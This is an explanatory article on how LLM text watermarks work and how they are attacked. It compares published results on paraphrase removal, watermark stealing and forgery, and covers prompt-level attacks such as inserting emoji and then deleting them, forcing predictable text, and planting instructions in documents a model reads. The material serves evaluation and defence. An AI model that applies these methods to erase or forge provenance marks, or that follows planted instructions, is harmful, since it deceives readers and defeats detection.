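# Adversarial attacks on watermarked LLM text and whether monitoring detects them

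## How a text watermark is written and read

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the word choices of a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The company that runs the model, called the provider, keeps a secret number called the watermark key, which it can later use to estimate whether its model wrote a passage. Readers don't notice the watermark, which adds no label or hidden characters to the text. Its only trace is that the words match the key more often than they would by chance.

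Providers now mark text on a large scale, mainly because European Union law requires it. A student may want to remove the mark by changing the text until the provider's detector no longer responds. Someone else may want to forge it, so that text the model never produced seems to come from the model. Others may give the model instructions, directly or hidden in a web page it reads, that weaken or exploit the mark. Whether an attack works is a separate question from whether the provider would notice it by monitoring its model's traffic. All of these attacks act on the step where a language model randomly chooses the next word.

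*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes two alternatives to watermarking. A provider can store everything its model writes and search the store for matches, but this means keeping every user's conversations. Anyone can also train a classifier to detect machine-written text, but such classifiers do badly on unfamiliar material, may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often, and depend on a difference between human and machine writing that may shrink as models improve. A watermark avoids both sets of problems because the provider adds a detectable signal to the text.

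### From ordinary chance to keyed chance

A language model writes one token at a time. Tokens are words or parts of words, and a model's vocabulary typically holds 50,000 or more. The model uses all the text so far, including the user's prompt, to compute a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. A sampler then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

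Operators can adjust the probabilities before the draw. Temperature flattens or sharpens them, top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the most likely tokens up to a chosen share of the total probability. These settings affect watermarking because they change how random the draw is, and a watermark depends entirely on that randomness.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could well be "grey" or "overcast", and a sampler ordinarily uses a random number to choose. A watermarking sampler instead feeds the last few tokens, called the seeding context, and the key into a hash function. The function outputs a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. That number, the seed, fixes a pseudorandom value for each token in the vocabulary, and the sampler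 favours tokens with high values.

The detector repeats this calculation at each position in a passage. It rebuilds the seed from the key and the preceding tokens, then looks up the value of the token that actually follows. These values are random in unmarked text but tend to be high in marked text. The detector combines them into a score and compares it with a threshold. Detection takes little compute because it doesn't require the model or the prompt. It also works on excerpts, since each seed depends only on the few tokens before it. Because of this dependence, edits weaken the watermark by disrupting both the changed token's value and the seeds for the next few tokens.

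### The red-green list

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the scheme that much later work builds on or attacks. In the simplest version, the sampler uses the previous token at each position to seed a random split of the vocabulary into equal green and red lists, then draws only from the green list. A writer without the key picks a green token about half the time, so the chance of writing T tokens with no red ones is about 1 in 2^T.

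This "hard" rule damages text wherever only one word will do. After "Barack" the next token is nearly always "Obama", and half the time the rule would forbid it. The authors therefore prefer a soft version:

1. The model computes its logits as usual.
2. The sampler hashes the previous token and uses the result to pick a green list holding a share g of the vocabulary.
3. It adds a fixed bias, δ, to the logit of every green token.
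4. It applies softmax to the altered logits and draws the next token.

If the green tokens together had probability q before step 3, they have probability q·e^δ / (q·e^δ + 1 − q) after it. The bias therefore has more effect when several tokens are plausible than when one is almost certain. With δ = 2, e^δ is about 7.4. If green and red were equally likely, the probability of a green token rises from 50% to 88%. If a single red token such as "Obama" had 99% of the probability, green rises only from 1% to 7%, and the model still picks "Obama" about 93% of the time.

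To read the mark, the detector counts the green tokens, G, in a text of T tokens and computes how far the count lies above what chance predicts:

z = (G − gT) / sqrt(T g (1 − g))

The term gT is the expected number of green tokens in text written without knowledge of the lists, and the square root is the standard deviation of that number. Suppose 140 of a passage's 200 tokens are green and g is 0.5. The expected number is 100, with a standard deviation of sqrt(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 7.07, so z = 40 / 7.07 = 5.66. An unmarked text would score that high about 8 times in a billion.

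### Thresholds, length and entropy

The provider chooses the detection threshold, trading false accusations against missed watermarks. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use z > 4, which in theory gives a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000, so about 30 of a million human-written texts would be flagged as machine-written. Published comparisons often use a looser rate of 1%, which corresponds to a z of about 2.33 and would wrongly flag 10,000 of the same million texts. Even 1% may be too loose for some uses. If 100 of 10,000 essays are watermarked and the detector finds 80% of watermarked texts, it flags 80 essays correctly and 99 wrongly at that rate.

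A watermark is easier to detect in longer text because the evidence grows faster than the noise. With 70% of tokens green, as in the example, z equals 0.4 times the square root of T. That gives 2.8 at 50 tokens, exactly 4 at 100, and 8 at 400. The watermark is equally strong in all three cases, but a short passage has too few tokens to show it reliably.

Nor does every token contribute equally. Entropy measures how open the choice of the next token is, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a variant they name spike entropy, which they compute from the token probabilities p as

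S = sum of p / (1 + c·p)

with a constant c that depends on the bias and the green share. S is lowest when one token is certain and approaches 1 when many tokens are about equally likely. They prove that the expected number of green tokens is at least g·e^δ·T·S / (1 + (e^δ − 1)g), where S is now the average over the text. If every token were certain, this bound would fall to gT, exactly what unmarked text scores.

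"A Watermark for Large Language Models" tested the bound on about 500 passages of 200 tokens each. OPT-1.3B, a small open model, generated them by continuing news-like web text, with g = 0.5 and δ = 2. Average spike entropy was 0.807, so the bound predicted an average of at least 142 green tokens per passage. The actual average was 159.5, which gives a z-score of about 8.4, and 98.4% of passages scored above the detection threshold of z = 4. The detector missed mostly low-entropy passages, typically ones in which the model repeated memorised text. It missed none of the three quarters of passages with the highest entropy.

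Those figures come from a small 2022 model, and newer models may be harder to watermark. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human preferences can reduce entropy further. Current commercial figures are lower, though they are for a different scheme and different text. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI's own results for unedited psychology passages. At a target false positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and about 95% of 400-token passages. Detection was substantially lower for mathematics. Detection is also difficult in code, because changing one token often breaks a program, and in proofread text, because the model chooses only a few corrections and the human author chose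 the rest.

The false positive rates may also be unreliable, because the formula for z treats each token as independent, and repetition breaks that assumption. If the key happens to make "Obama" green after "Barack", a human-written article about Obama gains dozens of green tokens from that one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026), which examines the statistical guarantees of seven text watermarks, does this by counting distinct pairs of context and token, and replaces the z-test with an exact binomial calculation. Even then, the guarantee depends on the green lists of different contexts being independent of one another. Dathathri and colleagues instead score thousands of human-written answers and set the threshold where 1% of them exceed it. This method requires fewer assumptions, but its result applies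 only to text resembling the sample. An evaluator should ask whether a provider's "1%" was calculated from a formula or measured on human text.

### Aaronson's sampling

The red-green bias makes green words more frequent than they would be under the model's own probabilities. In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a method that avoids this, now usually called Gumbel-max sampling.

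The key and the seeding context determine a pseudorandom number u_i between 0 and 1 for every token i in the vocabulary. The sampler picks the token with the largest u_i^(1/p_i), where p_i is the model's probability for that token. An unlikely token has a large exponent, which makes the result close to zero unless u_i is very close to 1, so unlikely tokens are rarely picked.

Picking the token with the largest u_i^(1/p_i) is the same as picking the one with the smallest −ln(u_i)/p_i. That quantity behaves like the waiting time for a random event that occurs at rate p_i, and among several such events, event i happens first with probability p_i. So if the u's are truly random, the sampler picks each token as often as the model would have without a watermark. The chosen tokens still tend to have high u's, and the detector can look for that.

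The detector computes −log(1 − u) for each token, which is large when u is close to 1, and adds up the results. In unmarked text each term averages 1, and the total for T tokens follows a Gamma distribution with mean T and standard deviation sqrt(T). In marked text the average depends on how uncertain the choice of token was. A token that had probability 1/n contributes 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n on average. A token that was certain (n = 1) therefore contributes 1, as in unmarked text, while one of two equally likely words contributes 1.5 and one of ten contributes 2.93. If every token in a 200-token marked passage were a choice between two equally likely words, the expected total would be 300, whereas unmarked text of that length would average 200 with a standard deviation of 14. As *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* points out, the Gamma calculation also relies on independence between contexts, so repetitive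 text causes the same problem as before.

In this scheme, the key and the context fully determine each token, so the same prompt can produce the same answer every time. Sander, Chang and colleagues at Meta (2026) build their watermark, TextSeal, on Gumbel-max sampling but generate text with two keys to restore some variety. OpenAI's textGrain is a related scheme. According to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), it combines the randomness of the red-green list with the unbiasedness of Gumbel-max sampling, and an explicit entropy budget limits how much of the sampler's randomness the watermark may use. Leaving the sampler more randomness makes the text less repetitive but the watermark weaker. The proposed detector still sums −log(1 − Y) over the tokens, where Y corresponds to Aaronson's u.

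### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues introduced, reaches a similar end by holding a knockout competition for every token. Its seeding context in their experiments is the last four tokens. From the resulting seed, a set of functions g_1, g_2, …, g_m gives each token in the vocabulary a string of pseudorandom scores, each either 0 or 1, with one score per round of the competition. (These g's have nothing to do with the green share g above.)

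With three rounds, the sampler first draws 2³ = 8 candidates for the next token from the model's ordinary probabilities. A likely token may well appear among them several times. The sampler pairs the candidates at random and keeps the one with the higher g_1 score in each pair, breaking ties with a coin toss. It then pairs the four remaining candidates and compares their g_2 scores, and compares the last two on g_3. The winner becomes the next token.

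Dathathri and colleagues use 30 rounds, or layers, in most of their experiments. Actually running all the rounds would take 2³⁰ candidates, more than a billion, for each token, but software can compute the winner's probabilities directly. One layer that compares candidates in pairs changes a token's probability from p to p × (1 + its score − the total probability of all tokens that scored 1). Repeating the calculation 30 times gives the final distribution. Each extra layer adds less evidence than the one before, because earlier layers have used some of the available entropy. On the open model Gemma 7B, 30 layers raised the time per token only from 15.53 to 15.62 milliseconds.

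The simplest detection score is the mean of all the scores that the text's tokens achieved:

Score = (sum of g over all T tokens and m layers) / (m × T)

Unmarked text should average 0.5. A passage of 200 tokens with 30 layers supplies 6,000 zeros and ones. If these were independent, the standard deviation of their mean would be about 0.006, so a mean of 0.52 would be about three standard deviations above 0.5. Later layers carry less signal than early ones, so a mean that gives early layers more weight works better. In the paper's tests, the best detector was a Bayesian one that learns from examples of marked and unmarked text. Google's *SynthID* documentation describes a version that answers "watermarked", "not watermarked" or "uncertain", depending on two thresholds that the operator tunes.

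When the same four tokens recur during writing, the seed repeats too, so the sampler favors the same next tokens again. In bad cases, the text falls into a loop. To prevent this, SynthID-Text keeps a list of the contexts it has already used. If the current context is on the list, the sampler draws the next token without the watermark. Dathathri and colleagues call this repeated context masking. The list usually lasts for one response, but an operator can extend it to cover the last K responses.

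At equal text length and a 1% false positive rate, answers from Gemma 7B were easier to detect when marked with the tournament than with Gumbel-max sampling. The advantage was larger where entropy was low and nearly disappeared where it was high. The tournament's own developers made this comparison. Sander and colleagues report that their own scheme, TextSeal, beats SynthID-Text.

### What "distortion-free" guarantees

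A watermark is "distortion-free" (or "non-distortionary") if, *averaged over all possible keys*, it leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. Providers often say that their watermarks leave the model's writing unchanged, and "distortion-free" is the technical form of that claim, but its meaning is narrower than it sounds.

Suppose the model gives "grey" a probability of 60% and "overcast" 40%, and the sampler runs a single tournament layer. Each word scores 0 or 1 with equal chance, so four combinations of scores are equally likely. The table lists how often "grey" wins under each combination, first with the usual two competitors per match and then with three.

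| Score of "grey" | Score of "overcast" | "Grey" wins, two competitors | "Grey" wins, three competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 0 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 0 | 84% | 93.6% |
| 0 | 1 | 36% | 21.6% |
| Average over the four | | 60% | 58.8% |

With two candidates in each match, the average probability of "grey" returns to exactly 60%, but with three it doesn't. SynthID-Text's non-distorting setting uses pairs. Its distorting setting puts more than two candidates into each match, which strengthens the watermark (the winner's average score in this example rises from 0.62 to 0.68) but shifts the model's word frequencies a little. A red-green list with δ = 2 would shift them further, to about 57% for "grey".

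The guarantee holds on average over keys, but a provider picks one key and keeps it. Under that key, this context always falls in the same row of the table. If that is the third row, "grey" follows those four tokens 84% of the time. Asking the same question a hundred times will therefore produce less variety than the unmarked model would give, and someone who collects enough outputs can start to learn the pattern.

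Dathathri and colleagues distinguish several strengths of non-distortion, because earlier papers had used the term for different things. The weakest, single-token non-distortion, covers one draw at a time, and the table demonstrates only this version. A stronger version covers a whole response, so that every possible response is as probable as before when averaged over keys. Pairs alone don't achieve this, because a recurring context makes separate draws depend on each other. Adding repeated context masking does. To cover K responses jointly, the masking list must span all K, which leaves more tokens unmarked and makes detection harder. They chose the single-response level for their main configuration and acknowledge that it somewhat reduces the variety between responses.

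None of these levels concerns security, so a watermark may be provably distortion-free and still be easy to erase or forge.

The claim that a non-distorting watermark preserves text quality has good support. Google sent a random fraction of live Gemini queries to a model with the watermark and an equal number to one without, then compared the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, both well within chance. In a smaller test, human raters compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and showed no significant preference on correctness, helpfulness or any of the three other aspects they rated. Thumbs ratings are a crude measure, and an average over millions of everyday chats could hide harm in some narrow use, but it is hard to argue that ordinary users would notice any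 loss of quality.

### Where text watermarks run, and who can read them

Gemini came first. Google has marked the text of its consumer Gemini products since 2024, with the non-distorting setting.

Anthropic followed in August 2026 with a version of SynthID-Text. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* states that every Claude model launched on or after 2 August 2026 carries the mark from launch, worldwide, in the company's own products and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. The company has since extended marking to many older models. For six of these, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the mark may not appear reliably when a developer changes temperature, top-p or top-k from the default. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) notes that users can't otherwise turn the mark off.

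OpenAI has moved more cautiously. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), published on 5 October, describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. According to Rijo, OpenAI planned to add textGrain over the following weeks to eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in the European Union, and to let developers anywhere switch it on for selected models. Elsewhere, ChatGPT's text stays unmarked by default. So even with an error-free detector, the absence of a mark is weak evidence that a person wrote the text.

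Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect it as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as that is technically feasible. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, two weeks after the European Commission published guidelines on it (DLA Piper, 2026). Systems already on the market before that date get a transition period. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reports that very short text is exempt. The provider's mark need not be visible to readers, and visible disclosure is largely the duty of whoever publishes the content, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*.

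A voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, signed by about 190 organisations including Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, sets out how to comply with the Act. According to Kirkland & Ellis (2026), its first draft committed signatories to several layers of marking rather than a single technique. A study published by the European Commission (2026) in May is the most useful reference for testing a watermark against attack, because it defines criteria for the Act's terms. Its criteria for "robustness" include resilience to editing, and those for "reliability" include how difficult the mark is to learn and forge. A compliant watermark should therefore withstand both removal and forgery as far as is feasible.

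Few people can currently check a text for a watermark. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, plus some businesses that must verify their own marked output. OpenAI grants access to its detector case by case to approved researchers and expert organisations. The public checking tools described in its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) cover only images and audio. Each detector reads only its own provider's watermark, because companies use different keys.

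Google has released SynthID-Text's code, so anyone can watermark the output of an open model and train a detector for it, but only with their own key. Outside evaluators therefore work largely with replicas. To test textGrain, *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* had to rebuild the detector from OpenAI's technical report.

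## Choosing which attacker to test against

An evaluator who has built a replica of a watermark still has to choose what kind of attacker to test it against, and the choice can greatly change the result. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) attacked a Gumbel-max watermark by replacing about one word in ten. They removed the mark from 1.5% of texts without a detector to guide them, and from 72% with a similar amount of editing when a detector showed them the score of every token. The evaluator should therefore decide what the attacker wants and what the attacker can see or control before running any test.

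### Four goals

A removal attack, which many papers call scrubbing, counts as successful only if the text stays useful, since deleting the passage would also remove the watermark.

Someone might use forgery, or spoofing, to blame a provider for a defamatory article that its model did not write. Milis and colleagues describe a "piggyback" attack, in which the forger takes a watermarked passage from the model and changes a few words, for instance by inserting a person's name into a damaging sentence. Most of the marked tokens remain, so the detector still flags the passage. A watermark that survives light editing is therefore easier to abuse in this way, though it is also harder to remove.

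Steering means getting the model to say or do something its operator or user doesn't want. A common method is prompt injection, which places instructions in material the model reads. Steering also works on models without a watermark, but a watermark could affect it, because the key replaces the randomness that would otherwise decide between, say, a token that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer.

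An attacker may also want to make the detector useless overall. In the earlier example of 10,000 essays, about 45% of the detector's flags were right. If someone adds 100 forged essays that the detector flags, that share falls to 29%, and a student who did use the model can now blame a forger. Ordinary use can also make flags harder to interpret. Anthropic notes that a translation by Claude carries the watermark, because Claude chose every word, even if a person wrote the original.

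### What the attacker can see and control

The attacker with the least access has only one finished text, which is all a student needs to disguise an essay. *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (2026) calls this a "no-box" attacker, who can edit the text but has no collection of other marked texts and can't query the model or its detector.

Other attackers act before the model generates the text. A user writes the prompt and can ask for a style or format that leaves the model few word choices in which to embed the watermark. Someone who plants instructions in a web page has less control than the user and may never see the model's answer.

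An attacker who can make many queries can collect watermarked text and look for the watermark's pattern. In *Know the Design, Pick the Attack*, Carmona, Irureta and colleagues (2026) tested forgers that learned from 200 to 12,000 watermarked texts.

How much a detector helps an attacker depends on what it returns. Milis and colleagues measured this on watermarked answers averaging 360 tokens, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Paraphrasing without a detector removed a Gumbel-max watermark from 70% of the answers. When the attacker could submit each paraphrase and get a yes or no, the figure rose to 81%, with less change to the text. Token scores raised it to almost 100%. Forgery succeeded less than 1% of the time with a yes-or-no detector, but up to 56% of the time with token scores. A detector that returns an exact p-value, the chance that unwatermarked text would score as high, reveals almost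 as much as token scores do, because the attacker can change a word and see how the p-value changes.

Some attacks need the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. *Character-Level Perturbations Disrupt LLM Watermarks* (2025) assumes that the provider's service doesn't reveal these probabilities, so an attack that needs them may not work against such a service.

No outsider should have the key, but an evaluator can give it to the attacker as a worst-case test, as *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* does. Carmona and colleagues similarly gave a forger the secret green lists of a watermark they had designed, and the detector still accepted only 56% of the forgeries. Apparently, writing text with enough green tokens is hard even for a forger who knows which tokens are green.

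Researchers disagree about how much of the watermark's design to reveal to the attacker. *Character-Level Perturbations Disrupt LLM Watermarks* assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the scheme, which rules out watermark stealing, where an attacker infers the key's pattern from a model's outputs. *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks* (2025) assumes an attacker with complete knowledge of the scheme. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, that a system should stay secure when everything except the key is public. The assumption fits current practice fairly well because the main providers have explained how their watermarks work, although outsiders don't know the exact versions that Anthropic and OpenAI run.

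An attacker who knows a watermark's design can choose to forge it or remove it, whichever is easier. Carmona and colleagues tested both attacks against several watermarks on the small model OPT-1.3B, with detectors set to a 5% false positive rate. The detector accepted 94% of the best forger's texts for a red-green list seeded by one previous token, but only 6% for SynthID-Text, close to the false positive rate. Editing did more damage to SynthID-Text. The most damaging edit destroyed 66% of the detector's ability to tell its output from unmarked text, compared with 37% for the red-green list. A one-token context recurs so often that an attacker can learn its green list, while a longer context like SynthID-Text's rarely repeats but breaks when any of its tokens changes. Testing only one of the two attacks would therefore make one of these watermarks look safer than it is.

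### MarkSec's comparison of attacks

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, ran ten attacks against six watermarks and recorded what access each attack requires. None of their attackers knows the key or the model's internal parameters. The study covers stealing, removal and forgery, but not steering or disabling the detector.

Li and colleagues treat stealing a watermark as a step towards removing or forging it. Stealing produces something reusable, such as a list of tokens that the key seems to favour. An attacker can then avoid those tokens to remove a mark or choose them to forge one. Li and colleagues therefore report direct removal, which needs no stealing, separately from removal guided by stolen information. For each attack, they also ask whether it needs the original prompt, live queries or the model's token probabilities.

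Li and colleagues applied six watermarks to three open chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The watermarks were the red-green list, SynthID-Text in its non-distorting setting, Unigram, SIR, UW and DIP. Unigram uses one fixed green list, and SIR bases its green list on the meaning of the preceding text. UW and DIP use the key to reshape the token probabilities and are designed to be distortion-free. The prompts came from three sets, with 100 each from web text, general instructions and book reports. The direct removal tests produced 26,096 attacked texts. They set the detectors to a target false positive rate of 1% but did not measure the actual rate on separate text.

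Li and colleagues score each removal attack in two ways. The removal rate is the share of texts flagged before the attack that the detector misses afterwards. The joint rate is the share of *all* attacked texts that the detector flagged before the attack and missed afterwards, and that scored at least 3 out of 5 for quality from Prometheus, a language model built for grading text. The table averages their published web-text results for the five direct attacks, weighting each combination of watermark and model equally.

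| Attack | Method | Needs besides the marked text and a helper model | Removal rate | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMP | Asks a language model to rewrite the whole passage | Nothing | 87% | 69% |
| DIPPER | Rewrites with a dedicated paraphrasing model | Nothing | 82% | 59% |
| SIRA | Finds suspicious phrases with a helper model and rewrites only those | Nothing | 90% | 51% |
| RW | Searches through many small rewrites for ones of good quality | The prompt | 79% | 36% |
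| SA | Replaces tokens using the marked model's own probabilities | The prompt and token probabilities | 85% | 29% |

SIRA removes the most marks, but a plain request to rewrite the passage produces the most usable text without a mark. SA has the most access but the lowest joint rate, which is the share of passages that lose the mark and still pass the quality check. Against SynthID-Text on Llama and Qwen, SA removed 186 of 191 detected marks, but only 49 of those passages passed the quality check. Plain rewriting removed 178 of 192, and 170 passed. When Li and colleagues raised the required quality grade from 3 to 4, plain rewriting's joint rate in this test fell only from 85% to 77%.

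A low joint rate can also mean that there was little watermark to remove. On general instructions, the detector found SynthID-Text's mark in only 113 of 200 answers before any attack. Plain rewriting removed 112 of those marks, and 104 of those answers passed the quality check. The joint rate was therefore 104 of the 200, or 52%, compared with 85% on web text. SIR's detector found almost no marks on the general instructions, so every attack had a joint rate of zero, which on its own would make the watermark look unbreakable.

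A model assigned the quality grades, and no independent human raters checked them. Li and colleagues screened the outputs for empty, repetitive or irrelevant text and found 254 invalid ones. Excluding these removed only 20 successes, and plain rewriting still ranked first. However, a passing grade doesn't guarantee that a passage kept all its facts.

Stealing the watermark did little to help attackers remove it. Li and colleagues tested stealing only on red-green lists, with four combinations of context length and green share. B4, the best of the five stealing-based attacks, had joint rates of 60% to 83%. It beat the best direct attack by 13 and 3 percentage points in two combinations and trailed it by 3 and 2 points in the other two.

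Stolen information mattered much more for forgery. With the DE-MARK attack, 98% to 100% of forged texts passed the detector, but only 47% to 64% also passed the quality check. The attack requires live queries and the model's token probabilities. Each test used about 20,000 token queries and took more than 11 hours to forge 100 texts. DE-MARK's forgery success needs independent replication, because its removal version failed on every text when the seeding context was three tokens long, while its forgeries almost always passed in the same settings.

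JSV, which learns from 30,000 samples and needs no probabilities, got at most 1% of its forgeries accepted. Carmona and colleagues tried the same method against a red-green list with a one-token context and reported that 94% of its forgeries were accepted. They used a different model and a looser threshold, and the attack's settings may also have differed. One failed test of an attack is therefore weak evidence that a watermark is safe from it.

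Of these attacks, plain rewriting matters most for a deployed watermark because it needs only the finished text and a second language model. The results for SA and DE-MARK apply only where the provider exposes token probabilities. SCTS, another stealing-based attack, doesn't need probabilities, but it sends the model a long series of tailored queries and took 40 to 46 hours to process 100 texts.

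### Realistic conditions

A test of a deployed watermark is realistic if it meets six conditions:

- The attacker may know the general design but not the key or the exact settings.
- The attacker makes no more queries than the provider's limits allow, and the evaluator reports how many.
- The passages are as long as those that people actually write with the model and check.
- The detector keeps one fixed, low false positive rate for every attack.
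- The text keeps its meaning after removal, or a forged text says what the forger wanted it to say.
- A likely attacker could afford the time and money, and has no cheaper way to get the same result.

An attack on short passages can seem more effective than it is, because the watermarks it removes were barely detectable to begin with. *Synthetic Text Detection in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) found that ordinary classifiers detect short machine-written texts better than watermark detectors do.

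Raising the detector's false positive rate lets more forgeries pass but makes removal harder, because the attacker has to push the score lower. Carmona and colleagues judged forgeries at a 5% rate, Li and colleagues aimed for 1%, and Milis and colleagues used 0.1%, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

The model should also run as it does in the real product, including the template that wraps each chat message. Li and colleagues compared the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B with its base model, using a red-green list with a 25% green share. With the usual chat template, plain rewriting's joint rate was 17 percentage points higher on the chat version. Without the template, the gap was 2 points.

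These conditions can matter a lot. Suppose a paper reports an attack that removes a watermark 95% of the time. The researchers watermarked 1,000 passages of 100 tokens each. The detector found the watermark in 700 of them, and the attack removed it from 665 of those 700. The attackers knew the length of the seeding context and could see the model's token probabilities.

An evaluator repeats the test on 1,000 passages of 400 tokens, at the same false positive rate but without that inside information. The detector now finds the watermark in 950 passages, and the attack removes it from 570, or 60% of those. Human readers judge that 380 of the 570 keep their original meaning. The attack takes 200 queries per passage, so the provider's limit of 100,000 queries covers only half of the passages. If successes are spread evenly, the attacker gets 190 usable texts out of 1,000, a success rate of 19%.

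The query limit is the least certain of these restrictions because a determined attacker could open more accounts, so the evaluator should report the result after each step as well as the final figure. Comparing the attack with a simpler one may matter more. If asking another model to reword the passages gives 400 usable texts without querying the watermarked model, few people would bother with the special attack, and 40% is the better estimate of the risk.

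The table shows how an attacker could use each kind of access to pursue each goal. Several of these methods may fail in practice, and an attacker may combine kinds of access.

| Attacker's access | Removal | Forgery | Steering | Making the detector useless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the prompt | Ask for a style or format that weakens the mark | Have the model repeat or translate a chosen text | Ask for forbidden output directly | Have the model translate or rewrite large amounts of human text |
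| Plants text in a document the model reads | Hide instructions that weaken the mark in another user's answer | Hide instructions to include a chosen passage | Inject instructions, perhaps worded to exploit the sampler | Weaken the mark for many users at once |
| Holds one finished text | Rewrite it | Change a few words and keep the mark | None | Circulate an altered text to discredit the mark |
| Collects many outputs | Learn which tokens the key favours and avoid them | Learn which tokens the key favours and use them | Learn which contexts make a wanted token more likely | Forge texts in bulk |
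| Queries a detector | Edit until it stops responding | Edit until it responds | None | Search for human text that it wrongly flags |
| Sees token probabilities | Find the tokens that the key favours with fewer samples, then avoid them | Find the tokens that the key favours with fewer samples, then use them | Measure how the key shifts a decision | Forge texts in bulk with fewer samples |
| Holds the key | Choose tokens with low scores | Choose tokens with high scores | Calculate which wording makes a wanted token win | Mark any text at will |

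## Testing instructions that weaken the mark

All the removal attacks that Li and colleagues ran start from a finished passage. A user can also weaken the watermark during generation by asking the model to write in a form that will carry little of it. This requires neither a second model nor knowledge of the key, and the user keeps the wording of the model they chose. Someone else could plant the same request in a document the model reads.

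An instruction in the prompt can affect only the model's probabilities, and the sampler applies the watermark key after the model has computed them. If a user types "don't watermark this answer", the model may reply that it won't, but the sampler marks that reply like any other because it doesn't process the text of the prompt.

Some watermarks rely entirely on a prompt instruction rather than a change to the sampler. The instruction asks the model to leave a pattern, such as starting its sentences with certain letters. The model may fail to follow this instruction, and another instruction can override it.

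An instruction can weaken a watermark in the sampler only indirectly. It can make the next token so predictable that the key has almost no effect on which token is chosen. Or it can have the model add text that the user later deletes, so that the detector computes its seeds from the wrong contexts.

### Forcing predictable text

Kirchenbauer and colleagues show two passages of about 200 tokens that their detector missed. In one, the model repeated an athlete's quotation almost word for word from memory, and the passage scored z = −1.13. The other, a hockey update full of dates and times in a fixed format, scored 2.40. Two open-ended passages of the same length scored 11.88 and 12.73.

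An instruction to fill in a rigid template or recite a known text would also weaken the mark. Suppose a 400-token answer would normally have 70% green tokens, which gives z = 8, but the instruction makes four fifths of the tokens certain. Those tokens are green only half the time, as in unmarked text, so the green share drops to 54% and z to 1.6. The answer would have to be 25 times as long, or 10,000 tokens, to reach z = 8 again.

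A detector can recover part of this loss by ignoring the predictable tokens. In the example, the other 80 tokens alone give z = 3.6. Identifying the predictable tokens is difficult, and earlier methods ran the original model again to do it. *Invisible Entropy* (2025) instead uses a small model to guess which tokens were predictable. On two sets of programming problems, the method performed as well as the best existing ones with 99% fewer parameters.

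Theory also gives some reason to think that watermarks can survive in fairly predictable text. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) constructs a scheme that withstands random word substitutions if a constant fraction of the tokens in a long enough stretch each carry one bit of entropy, the uncertainty of a coin toss. But a watermark can't be detected with either approach in a passage where nearly every token was certain.

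This attack takes one sentence and no special access, but it makes the output less useful. A student who needs an original essay can't get one from a template, and someone who asks the model to copy a text already has the text. The attack matters more for code or form letters, where the user wants predictable text anyway. The evidence is also indirect, because nobody had instructed the model to make the missed passages predictable.

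### Inserting symbols and deleting them

In January 2023 the prompt engineer Riley Goodside pointed out an easier attack, in which the user asks the model to put an emoji after every word, then deletes the emoji. Kirchenbauer and colleagues reproduce a screenshot of ChatGPT following such a request in December 2022. The screenshot shows that ChatGPT could write this way at the time, but it doesn't measure the effect on any watermark.

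The trick works because the detector scores a different text from the one the sampler generated. With an asterisk after each word, the earlier sentence about the weather includes "cold \* and \* grey". If the seeding context is one token, the asterisk seeds the choice of "grey". Once the user has deleted the asterisks, the detector seeds that position with "and" and gets an unrelated green list, which includes "grey" half the time. If every word were a single token, the whole passage would score about zero, however strongly the sampler had favoured green tokens.

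Words of several tokens keep a little of the mark, because their second token still follows their first. But the second token is usually easy to predict, so it carries little evidence. Schemes with longer contexts lose even that evidence. SynthID-Text uses a four-token context, so the context for "grey" would be "cold \* and \*" during writing and "today was cold and" during detection. Almost every context in the passage would change like this.

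Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe variants that change letters instead of adding symbols. The model might write every "a" as "e", or use a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin one, and the user reverses the change afterwards. In 2023 they considered these requests the strongest attacks on watermarking that they knew of, but noted that the model must be capable enough to follow the rule without writing worse. They also noted that adding one symbol per word roughly doubles the output, and that the extra tokens cost money and use up the model's context window.

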